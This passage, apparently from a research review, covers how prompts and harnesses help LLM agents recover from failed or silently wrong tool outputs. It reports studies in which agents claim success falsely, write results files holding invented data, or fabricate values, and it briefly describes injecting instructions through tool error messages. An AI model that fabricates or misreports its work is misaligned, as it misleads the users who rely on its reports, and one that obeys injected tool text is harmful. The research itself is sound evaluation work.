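The flag shows that a call failed, but not whether a retry will help. Woo and colleagues cite an audit of Model Context Protocol servers in which such fields marked 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures but never gave a cause or a repair. This missing information matters, because the guidance mentioned earlier, which was based on each fault's exact type, did better than their rule-based notes even though it was placed in the tool return, the weaker position. They suggest that the harness, which has information about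 what its tool did, should mark the kind of failure, and that the software running the model should then deliver the note in a new user message. They have not tested this combination.

Notes in user messages also carry a security risk. Models tend to give user messages more authority than tool output, and the note repeats the tool's error text. A malicious service could put an instruction in an error message, and the harness would pass it on as if the user had written it. Woo and colleagues mention this risk but did not measure it. They also advise limiting automatic retry guidance to calls that are safe to repeat, which would exclude the lamp order unless the agent or the service can rule out a duplicate.

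### Recovery advice for particular tools

A general instruction to try another source doesn't tell the agent that the daily report can replace the inventory API. *Bench2Robust* tests a more specific prompt, called Bayesian Tool Memory, which adds three kinds of information to the system prompt (the instructions at the start of the conversation):

- a map of alternatives, which lists the tools that can replace a failed one and how detailed their data is
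- rules, such as to retry at least once, to confirm every field before an irreversible action, and to hand the customer over to a human only after retries and alternatives have failed
- statistics on how often the agent eventually completed its task after a given tool produced a given error.

The statistics come from earlier runs. For each tool and error, the researchers model the chance of eventual success as a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. Its parameter α grows with the number of successes and β with the number of failures, and the prompt gives the average, α/(α+β). If α is 15 and β is 5 for timeouts of the inventory API, the prompt gives 75%. It advises the agent to retry when this figure is high, and to switch to an alternative when this figure is low and the alternative's is high. However, 75% is the share of whole tasks that succeeded,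 not the probability that the next retry will work.

The main test used 402 customer-service tasks for an online shop and a small model, Qwen3-4B. Each tool call had a 60% chance of working normally and otherwise produced one of nine faults, six reported and three silent. The fault rate was deliberately harsh and does not estimate how often real APIs fail. The recovery prompt raised the share of completed tasks from 20.1% to 36.9%. When the agent also had five alternative tools, the share rose from 31.9% to 43.6%. Success without faults hardly changed (64.3% versus 65.3%).

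The benefit was smaller in other settings. Qwen3-8B improved from 33.3% to 39.3% on the same tasks without the extra tools. With prompts adapted to each field, Qwen3-4B improved from 30.7% to 36.6% on airline tasks. Its improvement on telecom tasks, from 19.3% to 21.1%, was within the noise.

These results come from a version that updates its statistics after every task, using the benchmark's verdict on whether the agent succeeded. The method still counts as prompt-only because an ordinary program can do the counting, but few deployed agents receive a reliable verdict after each task. A separate comparison on all 1,339 shop tasks shows what fixed text can do:

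| Text added to the prompt | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 23.2% |
| Statistics only | 24.9% |
| Rules and map of alternatives, with uninformative statistics | 33.7% |
| Rules, map and statistics | 37.8% |
| The same, with statistics updated after every task | 41.6% |

Most of the gain came from the rules and the map, which a developer who knows the tools could write by hand. The experiment does not measure their separate effects. The 1,339 tasks include the ones the researchers used to calculate the statistics, so the statistics may help somewhat less on new tasks.

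The effect varied widely with the type of fault. Success rose by 18 to 25 points on timeouts, rate limits, server errors and garbled responses, and by about 12 points on authorization errors and changed data formats. It rose by less than 3 points on outdated values and fell by 4.6 points when the tool returned a false value. Advice on how to recover seems to help mainly when the agent can tell that it needs to recover.

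Recovery also took more work. In the runs with faults and no added tools, average token use rose from about 70,000 to 110,000, and the number of steps rose from 10.3 to 12.8.

The right policy also depends on the environment. Most faults in *Bench2Robust* can occur at most twice in a row on the same tool, so even a 403 "forbidden" error usually clears by the third call. In ToolMaze, the same error is permanent. Prompting a model never to retry after a 403 would therefore be right in ToolMaze and mostly wrong in *Bench2Robust*, which is a reason to write recovery rules for particular tools and test them on those tools.

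### Honest reports when recovery is impossible

Sometimes no retry or alternative works. *Bench2Robust* creates such cases for training but does not score them, because the benchmarks it builds on give no credit for stopping correctly. Yet users depend on the agent's final message in these cases. If the ordering API is down all day, for example, the manager needs to learn from that message that no lamps are coming.

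Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, tested only the model's final message to the user. Each of their 100 invented tasks gives the model a user's request and the record of a failed tool call, and the model writes its reply. The tasks cover unavailable web pages, missing attachments, failed programs, denied permissions and outdated data. In four-fifths of the tasks, the user also pressures the model by suggesting the expected answer, claiming urgency, demanding a choice between fixed options or asking it to conceal the failure.

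The researchers compared three policies:

- The baseline asks for an accurate and helpful response.
- The transparency instruction also forbids the model to claim that it saw, checked or completed anything without support, and asks it to disclose the limitation and suggest a next step.
- The evidence contract requires a reply with four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

If the ordering API had timed out, a reply under the evidence contract might read:

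- Status: order not confirmed.
- Evidence: the ordering service timed out and returned no order number.
- Limitation: the order may or may not have gone through.
- Next action: check the list of orders before trying again.

The contract policy is a prompt, so it meets the definition of a prompt-only method. Under all three policies, the model receives the same request and failed tool call and writes one reply. Zhu, Xie and colleagues state that the contract is not an evaluator or a verification stage, and they call for "prompt ablations", tests that remove parts of the prompt, to find out which part matters. Because no software checks the reply, a model can write a false statement in the evidence field.

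Human annotators read all 3,600 replies from six models. The table shows how often each model falsely claimed success.

| Policy | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron Super 3 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Ministral 8B 3.0 | Amazon Nova Micro | Llama 3.1 8B | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34.0% | 26.5% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 22.8% |
| Transparency instruction | 3.0% | 20.5% | 5.5% | 19.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% | 9.3% |
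| Evidence contract | 0.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Invented details, such as a summary of a file that the model never received, fell from 28.3% to 14.3% with the plain instruction and 0.8% with the contract. Useful replies rose from 74.9% to 89.2% and 98.8% respectively, so the models did not avoid false claims just by refusing to help. The plain instruction worked well for Claude and GPT but left Nemotron and Ministral with false claims in about a fifth of their replies, while the contract worked for all six models.

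The baseline figures reflect pressure from the user more than ordinary use. For the first three models in the table, false success reached 85% when the user demanded a choice, as in "Answer only yes or no: did the order go through?" It was close to zero when the user applied no pressure, and also when the user claimed urgency or suggested an answer. Forced-choice tasks account for 17 of these models' average 28.5 points of false success. The contract may help in such cases because it gives the model somewhere to write an answer other than yes or no, but the experiment cannot confirm this because the contract's wording, rules and format all changed together.

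Two features of the test may make the contract look better than it is. The annotators did not see which policy had produced a reply, but they could often tell from the four fields, and the paper reports no check of whether a second annotator would have agreed. More importantly, every tool in the benchmark had failed. A model that must always fill in a "limitation" field might start to express doubt about orders that went through, and the benchmark has no task that would reveal this.

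A small experiment by Woo and colleagues restored honest reporting in a full tool-use loop. A coding agent had to fetch data from a service, write the results to a file and run tests, but the service always returned an access-forbidden error. With a note and guidance after the error, the agent reported the access problem in all 12 runs, after a single request each time, and never wrote a results file. Without the note, Qwen3-8B reported the problem in 67% of runs and Qwen3-32B in 50%. They also wrote results files, which could only contain invented data, in 33% and 50% of runs respectively.

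Some of the apparently honest reports in the runs without the note were misleading. The researchers identified reports by keywords and then read every final message. In one of the seven messages counted as reports in these runs, the model claimed that the tests had passed. In two others, it mentioned the error but had left an invented results file behind. A check of the final message alone would have missed those files. The percentages are rough because there were only six tasks per model.

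## Prompts for wrong outputs that look right

When an inventory API returns a count of 212 from a stale database, the agent sees nothing unusual. A prompt for reported failures can tie its advice to a trigger, such as an error code, but silent errors provide no trigger. The prompt has to make the model doubt results that look normal, and that instruction also applies to every correct result.

Agents behave much better when the tool's response marks the failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) measured how often agents gave a value that no tool had supplied or made up an excuse for not giving one. The share ranged from 10% to 25% depending on the prompt, but whether the response marked the failure had by far the largest effect. None of the nine production prompts the study audited specified what an agent should do when a tool fails.

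General plausibility checks catch only some silent errors. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) gives the example of a tool that returns an amount of money but attaches it to the wrong store. The amount is positive and within the usual range, so it passes plausibility checks. To find the error, the agent has to compare the result with the source table, which lists the correct amount for each store.

### How much wrong outputs hurt

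In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) compared silent errors with other disturbances. They gave seven models tasks that each needed one call to a simulated tool, and disturbed the process at one of four points, at light, medium or heavy severity.

| What the researchers changed | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| Names and descriptions of the tools | 91.8% |
| Wording of the user's request | 77.3% |
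| Execution (timeouts, partial results, unclear error messages) | 68.8% |
| Content of the tool's output | 45.5% |

Changes to the output did the most damage to every model, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in only 56.8% of these cases. However, besides silent errors, the last row includes outputs with renamed or rearranged fields (46.0%) and missing evidence (14.2%). The other two kinds, wrong values and competing candidate answers, are closest to silent errors, and the published averages imply a success rate of about 61% for them. That is still lower than for any other disturbance, but not by much.

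Missing evidence also made some tasks very hard for anyone. A human annotator examined 20 of the heavy cases and found the correct answer at least partly recoverable in only seven. Each task also allowed only one tool call, so the models could not consult a second source, whereas the lamp agent could check the daily report.

### The broken calculator

Much of the research on prompts for silent errors builds on a 2024 experiment by Sun and colleagues. They generated 300 equations such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with three whole numbers and two operations. The numbers went up to 20, 100 or 1,000 in size, depending on difficulty. The model received an equation with a calculator's output and had to give the answer.

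In the main condition, the output was always wrong. The researchers corrupted it in one of three ways, shown here for a correct answer of 25:

- Digit replacement changes one digit (21).
- Magnitude shift inserts or removes digits (205).
- Sign inversion turns a positive number negative or the reverse (−25).

The model could not call the calculator again. It could only accept the output or work out the answer itself.

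Without a calculator, GPT-3.5 solved 61% of the equations when asked directly and 80% when asked to reason step by step. A correct calculator output raised its accuracy to 99%, and a wrong one lowered it to 23%. All five models did worse when given a wrong output than when using their best method without a tool. They tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it.

Sun and colleagues then tried three additions to the prompt:

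- The disclaimer warned that "The tool can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked the model to verify the output.
- The confidence score added a number between 0 and 1 to the disclaimer, presented as the tool's confidence in its output.
- The checklist asked whether the sign, the magnitude, the last digit and all the other digits were correct.

The table shows accuracy when the models reasoned step by step. The models had no calculator in the first column, and every calculator output was wrong in the other columns.

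| Model | No calculator | No warning | Disclaimer | Confidence score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80% | 46% | 81% | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 86% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| Command-R | 52% | 29% | 42% | 44% | 47% |
| Command-R+ | 76% | 60% | 84% | 82% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90% | 93% | 95% | 95% | 90% |

The disclaimer raised GPT-3.5 from 46% to 81%, but GPT-4 only from 86% to 89%, because GPT-4 already ignored most of the wrong outputs. The other two additions, a confidence score and a checklist, did little better, although they contained information that a developer would rarely have. The researchers calculated the confidence score by comparing the wrong output with the correct answer, and the checklist named the kinds of corruption they had used.

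With the disclaimer, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about as well as without a calculator, which suggests the disclaimer mainly led them to do the arithmetic themselves. Command-R+ and Gemini did somewhat better than without a calculator, perhaps because an output with one wrong digit still contains most of the correct answer.

The disclaimer's effect also depended on telling the model to reason step by step. Without that instruction, the disclaimer raised GPT-3.5 only from 23% to 53%, and Command-R fell from 16% to 14%. Kaynar and colleagues found a similar effect in agents that worked with real files and databases, where removing step-by-step reasoning increased fabrication by 8.3 percentage points. In the calculator test, combining worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-3.5 to 87% with no warning in the prompt, but Command-R fell to 11%.

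These models are now several generations old. GPT-4 gained only a little from a warning, but in ToolMaze some much newer models improved considerably on silent errors when warned.

### Accepting or rejecting an output

If every output in a test is wrong, a model isn't penalized for distrusting all of them. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a second test with the 300 wrong outputs and 300 correct ones. The model only had to accept or reject each output, so always giving the same verdict would score 50%.

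Without a warning or step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 and Gemini each judged 92% of the outputs correctly, GPT-3.5 79% and Command-R 62%. Adding the warning raised GPT-3.5 to 86% and the other three by two or three points. With step-by-step reasoning, the warning lowered GPT-3.5's score from 70% to 67%. The same warning had raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 35 points when every output was wrong.

The difference comes from how often the models rejected correct outputs. Without a warning, the two smaller models, GPT-3.5 and Command-R, mostly made the mistake of accepting wrong outputs. With any of the three additions, they rejected far more outputs, including many correct ones. The larger models made both kinds of error at similar rates.

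Step-by-step reasoning contributed to false distrust because models sometimes copied the equation incorrectly. A model that wrote 9 × (20 + 17) instead of 9 × (20 + 7) would get 333 and reject the correct answer, 243. Sun and colleagues suggest having the model solve the equation first and then compare its answer with the tool's in a separate call. They did not test this, and if the harness made the second call, the method would no longer be prompt-only.

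Models rejected a wrong output more often when more of its characters differed from the correct answer. The numerical size of the error mattered less. Rejections dropped sharply when the correct answer was above one million, where a calculator is most useful.

The larger models also detected most errors in equations they could not solve themselves. This is plausible because checking can be easier than solving. For example, someone who can't multiply 120 by 131 in their head can still see that the result must end in zero.

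### Errors in a robot's tools

Sun and colleagues also tested errors that tools made on their own. They used ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated robot does household tasks, and two tools from an existing robot system: a planner that suggests the robot's next action and a detector that lists the objects in a camera image. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro saw the image and the state of the task, and judged 490 planner outputs and 214 detector outputs. The models were supposed to reject actions that would fail and detection errors that mattered for the task.

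The researchers scored the verdicts with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that are flagged). The best scores on the planner were 60 for GPT-4o and 65 for Gemini, and the best on the detector were 69 and 67. These scores are modest, since a model that flags everything gets an F1 of 67 if half of the cases are real.

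Step-by-step reasoning helped more than the disclaimer. On the planner, reasoning alone raised GPT-4o's score from 43 to 57, and adding the disclaimer lowered it to 55. A checklist of common failures, such as an object out of reach or an obstacle in the path, raised it to 60. Confidence scores lowered F1 in seven of the eight comparisons. These confidence scores came from the detector itself or from the success of the robot's last five actions. Unlike the calculator's scores, they did not depend on the correct answer.

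The models also rejected many detector outputs whose mistakes did not matter for the task, and their accuracy was extremely low on outputs with no mistakes. They could often recognise a poor detection result but had trouble judging whether its errors were important.

### What the model can fall back on

A model that rejects a calculator's output can do the sum itself, but it can't replace a wrong search result with a fact it never learned. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by comparing agents that received correct search results, wrong ones or none. All the agents had the same prompt, available actions and limit of eight steps.

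Their main test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. F1 here measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

| Model | No results | Correct results | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.7 | 65.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 44.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4 | 42.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 | 39.1 | 0.1 |

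All four models did worse with wrong results than with none. The wrong results in the table were paragraphs from pages the agent had not asked for. With more plausible distractors, from pages on related topics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still well below the 22.3 it reached without results. The pattern was the same in a small test with a faulty calculator, where Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of the word problems with correct outputs, 52% with none and 14% with wrong ones.

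An agent can score low without believing the false evidence. When the results were wrong, GPT-4o used 7.8 of its eight steps on average, so it may often have kept searching until it ran out. A single error did much less harm, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 39.1 when only the first search result was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies with 30%, 50% or 70% of the results corrupted. One was a sceptical prompt warning the agent that tool feedback might be unreliable. The other was re-querying, in which the software runs each search twice and passes the result to the agent only if the two versions share at least half of their words. Otherwise, the agent reads that the search found nothing. Re-querying changes the harness rather than the prompt, but it adds no model calls. The table shows the change in F1.

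| Remedy | Model | 30% corrupted | 50% corrupted | 70% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | +4.9 | +2.9 | +5.7 |
| Sceptical prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | +3.2 | +4.6 | +1.4 |
| Re-querying | Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 | +3.6 | +5.9 |
| Re-querying | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.8 |

The sceptical prompt helped both models by only a few points. Re-querying helped Qwen but harmed Llama. Zhang and colleagues explain this by hypothesising that rejecting bad evidence helps only if the model can answer without it. Qwen scores 22.3 without any results and Llama only 2.9, so Llama has almost nothing to gain when the software removes a bad result.

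They tested this hypothesis only on Qwen, by dividing 300 questions into those the model seemed able to answer from memory and the rest. They divided the questions in four ways at each corruption rate, which gave 12 comparisons. Before the test, they set a threshold of p < 0.01 for both groups, where p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if re-querying had no effect.

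None of the 12 comparisons met the threshold for both groups. At 70% corruption, re-querying clearly helped on the questions that Qwen knew, raising the share of correct answers by 26 to 50 points, with p at or below 0.001 in all four versions. The evidence that it hurt on the other questions is weak. The changes ranged from zero to a loss of 8.2 points, and the smallest p was 0.03, which is not very convincing among 12 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues call the result directional evidence rather than proof.

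The largest gain, 50 points, is also partly due to how the known questions were chosen. In that version, they were the questions Qwen had answered correctly when it received no results. At 70% corruption, re-querying withheld 92% of all results, so Qwen again had almost none and could be expected to answer the same questions correctly.

Another possible reason for the harm to Llama is that re-querying blocked correct results. Zhang and colleagues report that it never let a corrupted result through, but not how many correct ones it blocked. If corruption strikes each of the two searches independently, both are correct 49%, 25% and 9% of the time at the three corruption rates. The software accepted 51%, 23% and 8% of results, very close to these figures, so it probably discarded most results in which only one version was wrong. At 70% corruption, that would mean discarding about seven in ten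 correct results, a serious loss for a model that depends on search.

Re-querying would also miss an error that repeats exactly, such as the stale stock of 212.

The hypothesis fits the sceptical prompt less well. Llama gained up to 4.6 points from the prompt although it knew very few of the answers. The prompt leaves every result in the conversation, so the agent can search again and still use the correct ones, whereas re-querying removes correct results before the agent sees them.

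A prompt can also make an agent sound more doubtful without changing what it does. In Qwen2.5-7B's runs, more hedging in the first step was associated with failure rather than recovery. Yang and colleagues found that agents sometimes questioned a tool's output in their reasoning but still passed it on to the user without a warning.

### Optional and mandatory checks

In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) asked whether agents check more reliably when they have to. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 31 mathematical problems under four policies. Hidden software replaced the result of at most one tool call per problem with a wrong value.

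1. No check. The agent uses its tools and submits an answer.
2. Mandatory reflection. After the agent submits an answer, the harness asks it to check its reasoning, tool use and result. The agent can flag a tool result as wrong and recompute it, and then submits again.
3. Optional reviewer. The agent may ask a fresh copy of the model to check a result. The reviewer sees the problem and the result but not the agent's reasoning.
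4. Optional second method. The agent may call a tool that checks a result by a different mathematical operation, for example by substituting the solutions into the equation.

All four versions began with an instruction to use the tools rather than calculate by hand, which may have discouraged the agents from checking.

| Policy | Model calls added by the harness | Haiku, wrong result | Sonnet, wrong result | False distrust (each model) |
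|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | None | 72.4% | 81.5% | Not applicable |
| Mandatory reflection | At least one per problem | 100% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Optional reviewer | One whenever the agent asks | 79.3% | 80.0% | 0% |
| Optional second method | None | 79.3% | 84.6% | 0% |

Mandatory reflection worked best, but it isn't a prompt-only method because the harness sends the model an extra request after every first answer. The optional reviewer also needs an extra model call whenever the agent uses it. The optional second method comes closest to prompting alone because the agent decides whether to use another turn for a check, but the developer still has to build the checking tool.

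The policies differed mainly in how often the agents checked tool results. When a tool returned a wrong result, they checked it 91% of the time under mandatory reflection, 69% with the optional reviewer and 75% with the optional second method. These figures include checks that the agents made on their own, such as repeating a calculation. Across the three policies, the agents answered correctly in 126 of the 128 cases they checked, but under the two optional policies they answered correctly in only 12 of the 31 cases they didn't check.

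The agents usually skipped the optional checkers, calling the reviewer in 7 of 54 cases and the second method in 19 of 55. In one problem, Sonnet had to find the remainder when 84 × 86 + 16 is divided by 19, and the tool returned 0 instead of 1. With the reviewer available, Sonnet correctly worked out the sum as 7,240 but still gave the remainder as 0, without calling the reviewer. Under mandatory reflection, it also submitted 0 at first. After the harness prompted it to check, it found that 19 × 381 is 7,239 and corrected the answer.

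These results do not prove that more checking caused the higher accuracy. Agents may check mainly when an error is easy to see. If so, the success rate of their checks would overstate how well forced checks work. The sample is also small, and the improvement from no check to mandatory reflection was statistically significant for Haiku (p = 0.008) but not for Sonnet (p = 0.06).

The test also made recovery easier than it often is in practice. The models could solve most of the problems without tools, and because only one call returned a wrong value, repeating it gave the correct one. In 11 of the 55 mandatory-reflection cases, the agent repeated the identical call, so some of the recovery may have come from the retry rather than from noticing the error.

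None of the four policies included a simple warning in the opening prompt, so the experiment cannot show whether mandatory reflection worked because of its wording or because it gave the model another turn.

### Rejecting correct outputs

The 3.2% false distrust rate under mandatory reflection is one of 31 problems for each model, and neither case led to a wrong final answer. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 17%. The zero rates for the optional policies are similarly uncertain, and agents that seldom check results also have few chances to reject a correct one.

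Agents sometimes ignore correct tool returns even without a warning. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested this with 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each task, the tool returned a value that differed from what a model was likely to remember, such as an unexpected share price. The tool's value counted as correct, so the model had to use it rather than its own. Another 250 tasks needed no tool.

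Among 19 models tested on 750 tasks, Llama-3.1-8B called the tool but did not use its result in 30.43% of tasks, Llama-3.1-70B in 11.17%, and the other 17 models in less than 6%. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B had the lowest rate, at 0.67%. Most models more often failed by not calling the tool. Even Grok-4.3, which had the best overall score, skipped the call in 11.8% of tasks.

A model may ignore a tool's result for reasons other than distrust. Llama-3.1-8B also called tools in 98% of the tasks that did not need one, which suggests poor control over tool use in general. Soni does not claim to know whether the values that models gave in place of the tool's result came from memory or elsewhere.

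The rate also varied by field. With a strict rule that looked for the tool's exact value in the answer, the median rate among the other 17 models was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. This rule counted some correct paraphrases as failures. Soni suggests that models may have stronger priors about share prices and market values, but the difference could also depend on the particular values in the tasks.

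In both ToolFailBench and the broken calculator test, a tool's output conflicts with what the model would expect, but the model should trust the tool in ToolFailBench and doubt the calculator. An instruction to prefer the model's own knowledge could therefore raise the score on the calculator test and lower it on ToolFailBench. Soni did not test any warnings, so the size of this effect is unknown.

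Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong. Let *q* be the share of wrong returns, *g* the warning's gain in accuracy on those returns and *l* its loss on correct ones. The warning raises overall accuracy if

$$q\,g > (1-q)\,l, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad q > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

Suppose the warning gains 35 points on wrong calculator outputs, as it did with GPT-3.5, and loses three points on correct ones. Yang and colleagues measured about that loss in web search when they told models to compare results with their own knowledge, though their prompts to verify results largely preserved accuracy. The warning would then help overall if more than about one output in 13 was wrong. With GPT-4's gain of three points, more than half would have to be wrong. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If ordering lamps that don't exist does more harm than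 a needless refusal, the warning is worthwhile at a lower error rate.

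## What a prompt cannot supply

Whether a warning does more good than harm depends partly on how well the model can tell wrong tool results from correct ones. A prompt can make a model look for errors, but it often can't supply the information the model needs to recognise one.

### The argument from missing evidence

Suppose that an agent has to convert a supplier's invoice from euros to dollars. An exchange-rate service returns 1.12 dollars per euro, but this is last week's rate. The case against relying on a warning has four steps:

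1. A fixed instruction, such as "tools can fail, so check every result", is the same whether the rate is current or stale. It therefore contains no information about this particular return.
2. To have a reason to reject a wrong return, the model needs knowledge of its own, an inconsistency in the conversation, or a second source.
3. Sometimes it has none of these. Its training data cannot include today's rate, 1.12 is a plausible figure, and the agent has no other tool.
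4. In such cases, an instruction can only make the model more suspicious of correct and stale rates alike.

If 50 of 1,000 such returns are stale and the warning leads the agent to reject a fifth of the 1,000 at random, it rejects 10 stale rates and 190 correct ones. If it rejects half, those numbers rise to 25 and 475. Either way, 5% of the rejected rates are stale, the same share as among all 1,000.

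More careful reasoning cannot help a model tell a current rate of 1.12 from a stale one when the two conversations are identical word for word. The model then rejects the rate with the same probability in both.

Step 1 applies to general warnings, but some instructions contain facts about a tool. If the developer states in the prompt that the service does not update at weekends, a model given today's date can infer that a rate returned on a Sunday may be out of date. But the developer has to know this in advance.

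### Suspicion and discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates a model's suspicion from its ability to discriminate. Let *H* be the share of wrong returns that the model rejects and *F* the share of correct returns that it rejects, which is its rate of false distrust. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.2) is about −0.84. The sensitivity *d′* and the criterion *c* are

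$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

Sensitivity (*d′*) measures how well the model tells wrong returns from correct ones. The criterion (*c*) is its threshold for rejecting a return, so a model with a lower criterion rejects more. In the exchange-rate example, *H* and *F* are both 0.2, so *d′* is 0 and *c* is 0.84. If the model rejected half of the stale rates and half of the correct ones, *c* would fall to 0, but *d′* would stay at 0. A model that rejected the same 190 correct rates would catch about 28 of the 50 stale ones if its sensitivity were 1, and about 44 if it were 2.

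Experiments on other tasks suggest that prompts mostly change the criterion. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt and measured how well they refused unsafe requests without refusing safe ones. All 13 had a lower threshold for refusing when the prompt emphasised refusal than when it emphasised answering. The kind of prompt affected sensitivity much less, and the direction of that effect varied between models.

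In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether an AI had written a text. The prompt stated what share of the texts came from AI, much as a prompt might warn how often a tool fails. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% made the models more likely to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, but their ability to tell AI texts from human ones stayed roughly the same. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares.

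A direct test with tools found no effect on either measure. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) injected faults into 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. Six models treated the tool's return as a problem in 91.3% of runs with a reported failure, 58.8% of runs with a silent error and 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded. By the formula above, sensitivity was about 2.0 for reported failures and 0.8 for silent errors.

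Kraishan then told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to "briefly check whether the result is what you expected" after every call. Detection of silent errors went from 60.6% to 59.6%, and neither that change nor the change in false alarms was significant. The test covers one instruction and one model family, so other wordings may do better. Many of the errors, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity, were detectable in principle, so missing evidence does not fully explain the result.

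A fixed instruction can have a large effect when the tool's return contains evidence of the failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 688 questions about internal records, and every tool return was unusable. Some returns contained a visible placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" under a status of "ok". The model gave a dishonest answer (an invented value or a false excuse) in 14.10% of cases. Requiring it to begin each answer with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED reduced the rate to 0.87%. Telling it to verify the return, without naming a failure state, reduced the rate only to 6.54%.

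The status line gave the model an accepted way to report a defect that it could often see. It would not help the model recognize that 1.12 is last week's rate. The test also included no usable returns, so it could not measure how often the instruction makes the model distrust a usable one.

### Looking for more evidence

However, an instruction can make the model look for evidence. "Compare the rate with a second service" adds no information by itself, but it leads the agent to make a call that may return some.

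This works only if there is another source that does not fail in the same way. Suppose the second service is also stale 5% of the time, independently of the first. Over 1,000 conversions, the two disagree about 95 times, including on 47 or 48 of the first service's 50 stale rates. In the other half of the disagreements, the second service is the stale one, so the agent still needs a timestamp or a third source to decide between them. If both services copy their rates from the same feed, they both return 1.12, and the agent can mistake their agreement for confirmation.

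An agent that rejects a tool's output also needs something to use in its place. This is probably why re-querying helped mainly on questions the model could answer from memory.

### How partial data becomes a false answer

An agent looks for a second source only if something leads it to. Kaynar and colleagues gave each of their 30 tasks an alternative route to the answer, yet 6% to 26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication, depending on the model. The type of fault explained more of the variation in fabrication than the model did. The table shows the results for six of the nine faults.

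| Fault | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Agents answered correctly far more often when a tool returned partial data than when it denied permission, but they also fabricated more than twice as often. The 38.3% fabrication rate with partial data may be too low for data that is really incomplete. In 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the fault changed nothing, for example because the tool's result had only one row.

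To separate the effect of what a tool returns from the effect of the fault type, the researchers kept the tool and the moment of failure the same and varied only the returned content. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with the message, while the difference for Llama-3.1-8B was small (37% versus 33%).

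Kaynar and colleagues call the acceptance of damaged data on first contact "silent ingestion". They contrast it with the explanation that agents invent answers under pressure after many failed retries. On persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for agents that retried three or more times. This does not prove that retrying protects against fabrication, because runs with partial returns, which never visibly fail, all fall in the group with few retries. When a tool denied access outright, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

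With a prompt that told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when a tool denied permission, but went from 38% to 40% when a tool returned partial data. An agent can follow this instruction only if it notices that data is missing. Step-by-step reasoning helps with that to some extent, since removing it raised fabrication on partial data to 52%. Supervision by a second model, combined with checks in code, reduced fabrication overall but helped least with partial data.

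### Checks in the harness

A harness can look for evidence of failure without relying on the model to detect a problem. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) presents SilentGuard, a harness for APIs that ignore part of a request but still report success. The researchers found these silent failures in 11 of 15 public research APIs. When they misnamed a filter in a request to ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, it returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225.

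SilentGuard checks what an API returns against invariants, which are relations that must hold if the API works correctly. Suppose a catalogue lists 340 white lamps, of which 212 are in stock and 128 are not. When the agent asks how many white lamps are in stock, the harness sends two more queries, one for white lamps that are not in stock and one for all white lamps. The first two counts must add up to the third, as 212 and 128 do here. If the API ignores the stock filter, all three queries return 340, and the check fails because the first two counts add up to 680.

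In general, let *F* now stand for a request with several conditions, *C* for one of them, *G* for the request without *C*, and *N* for the count that the API returns. Then

$$N(F)+N(G\wedge\neg C)=N(G)$$

The harness tests this identity for every condition in the request, which takes two extra queries per condition but no extra language model. If a count fails, the harness acts as follows:

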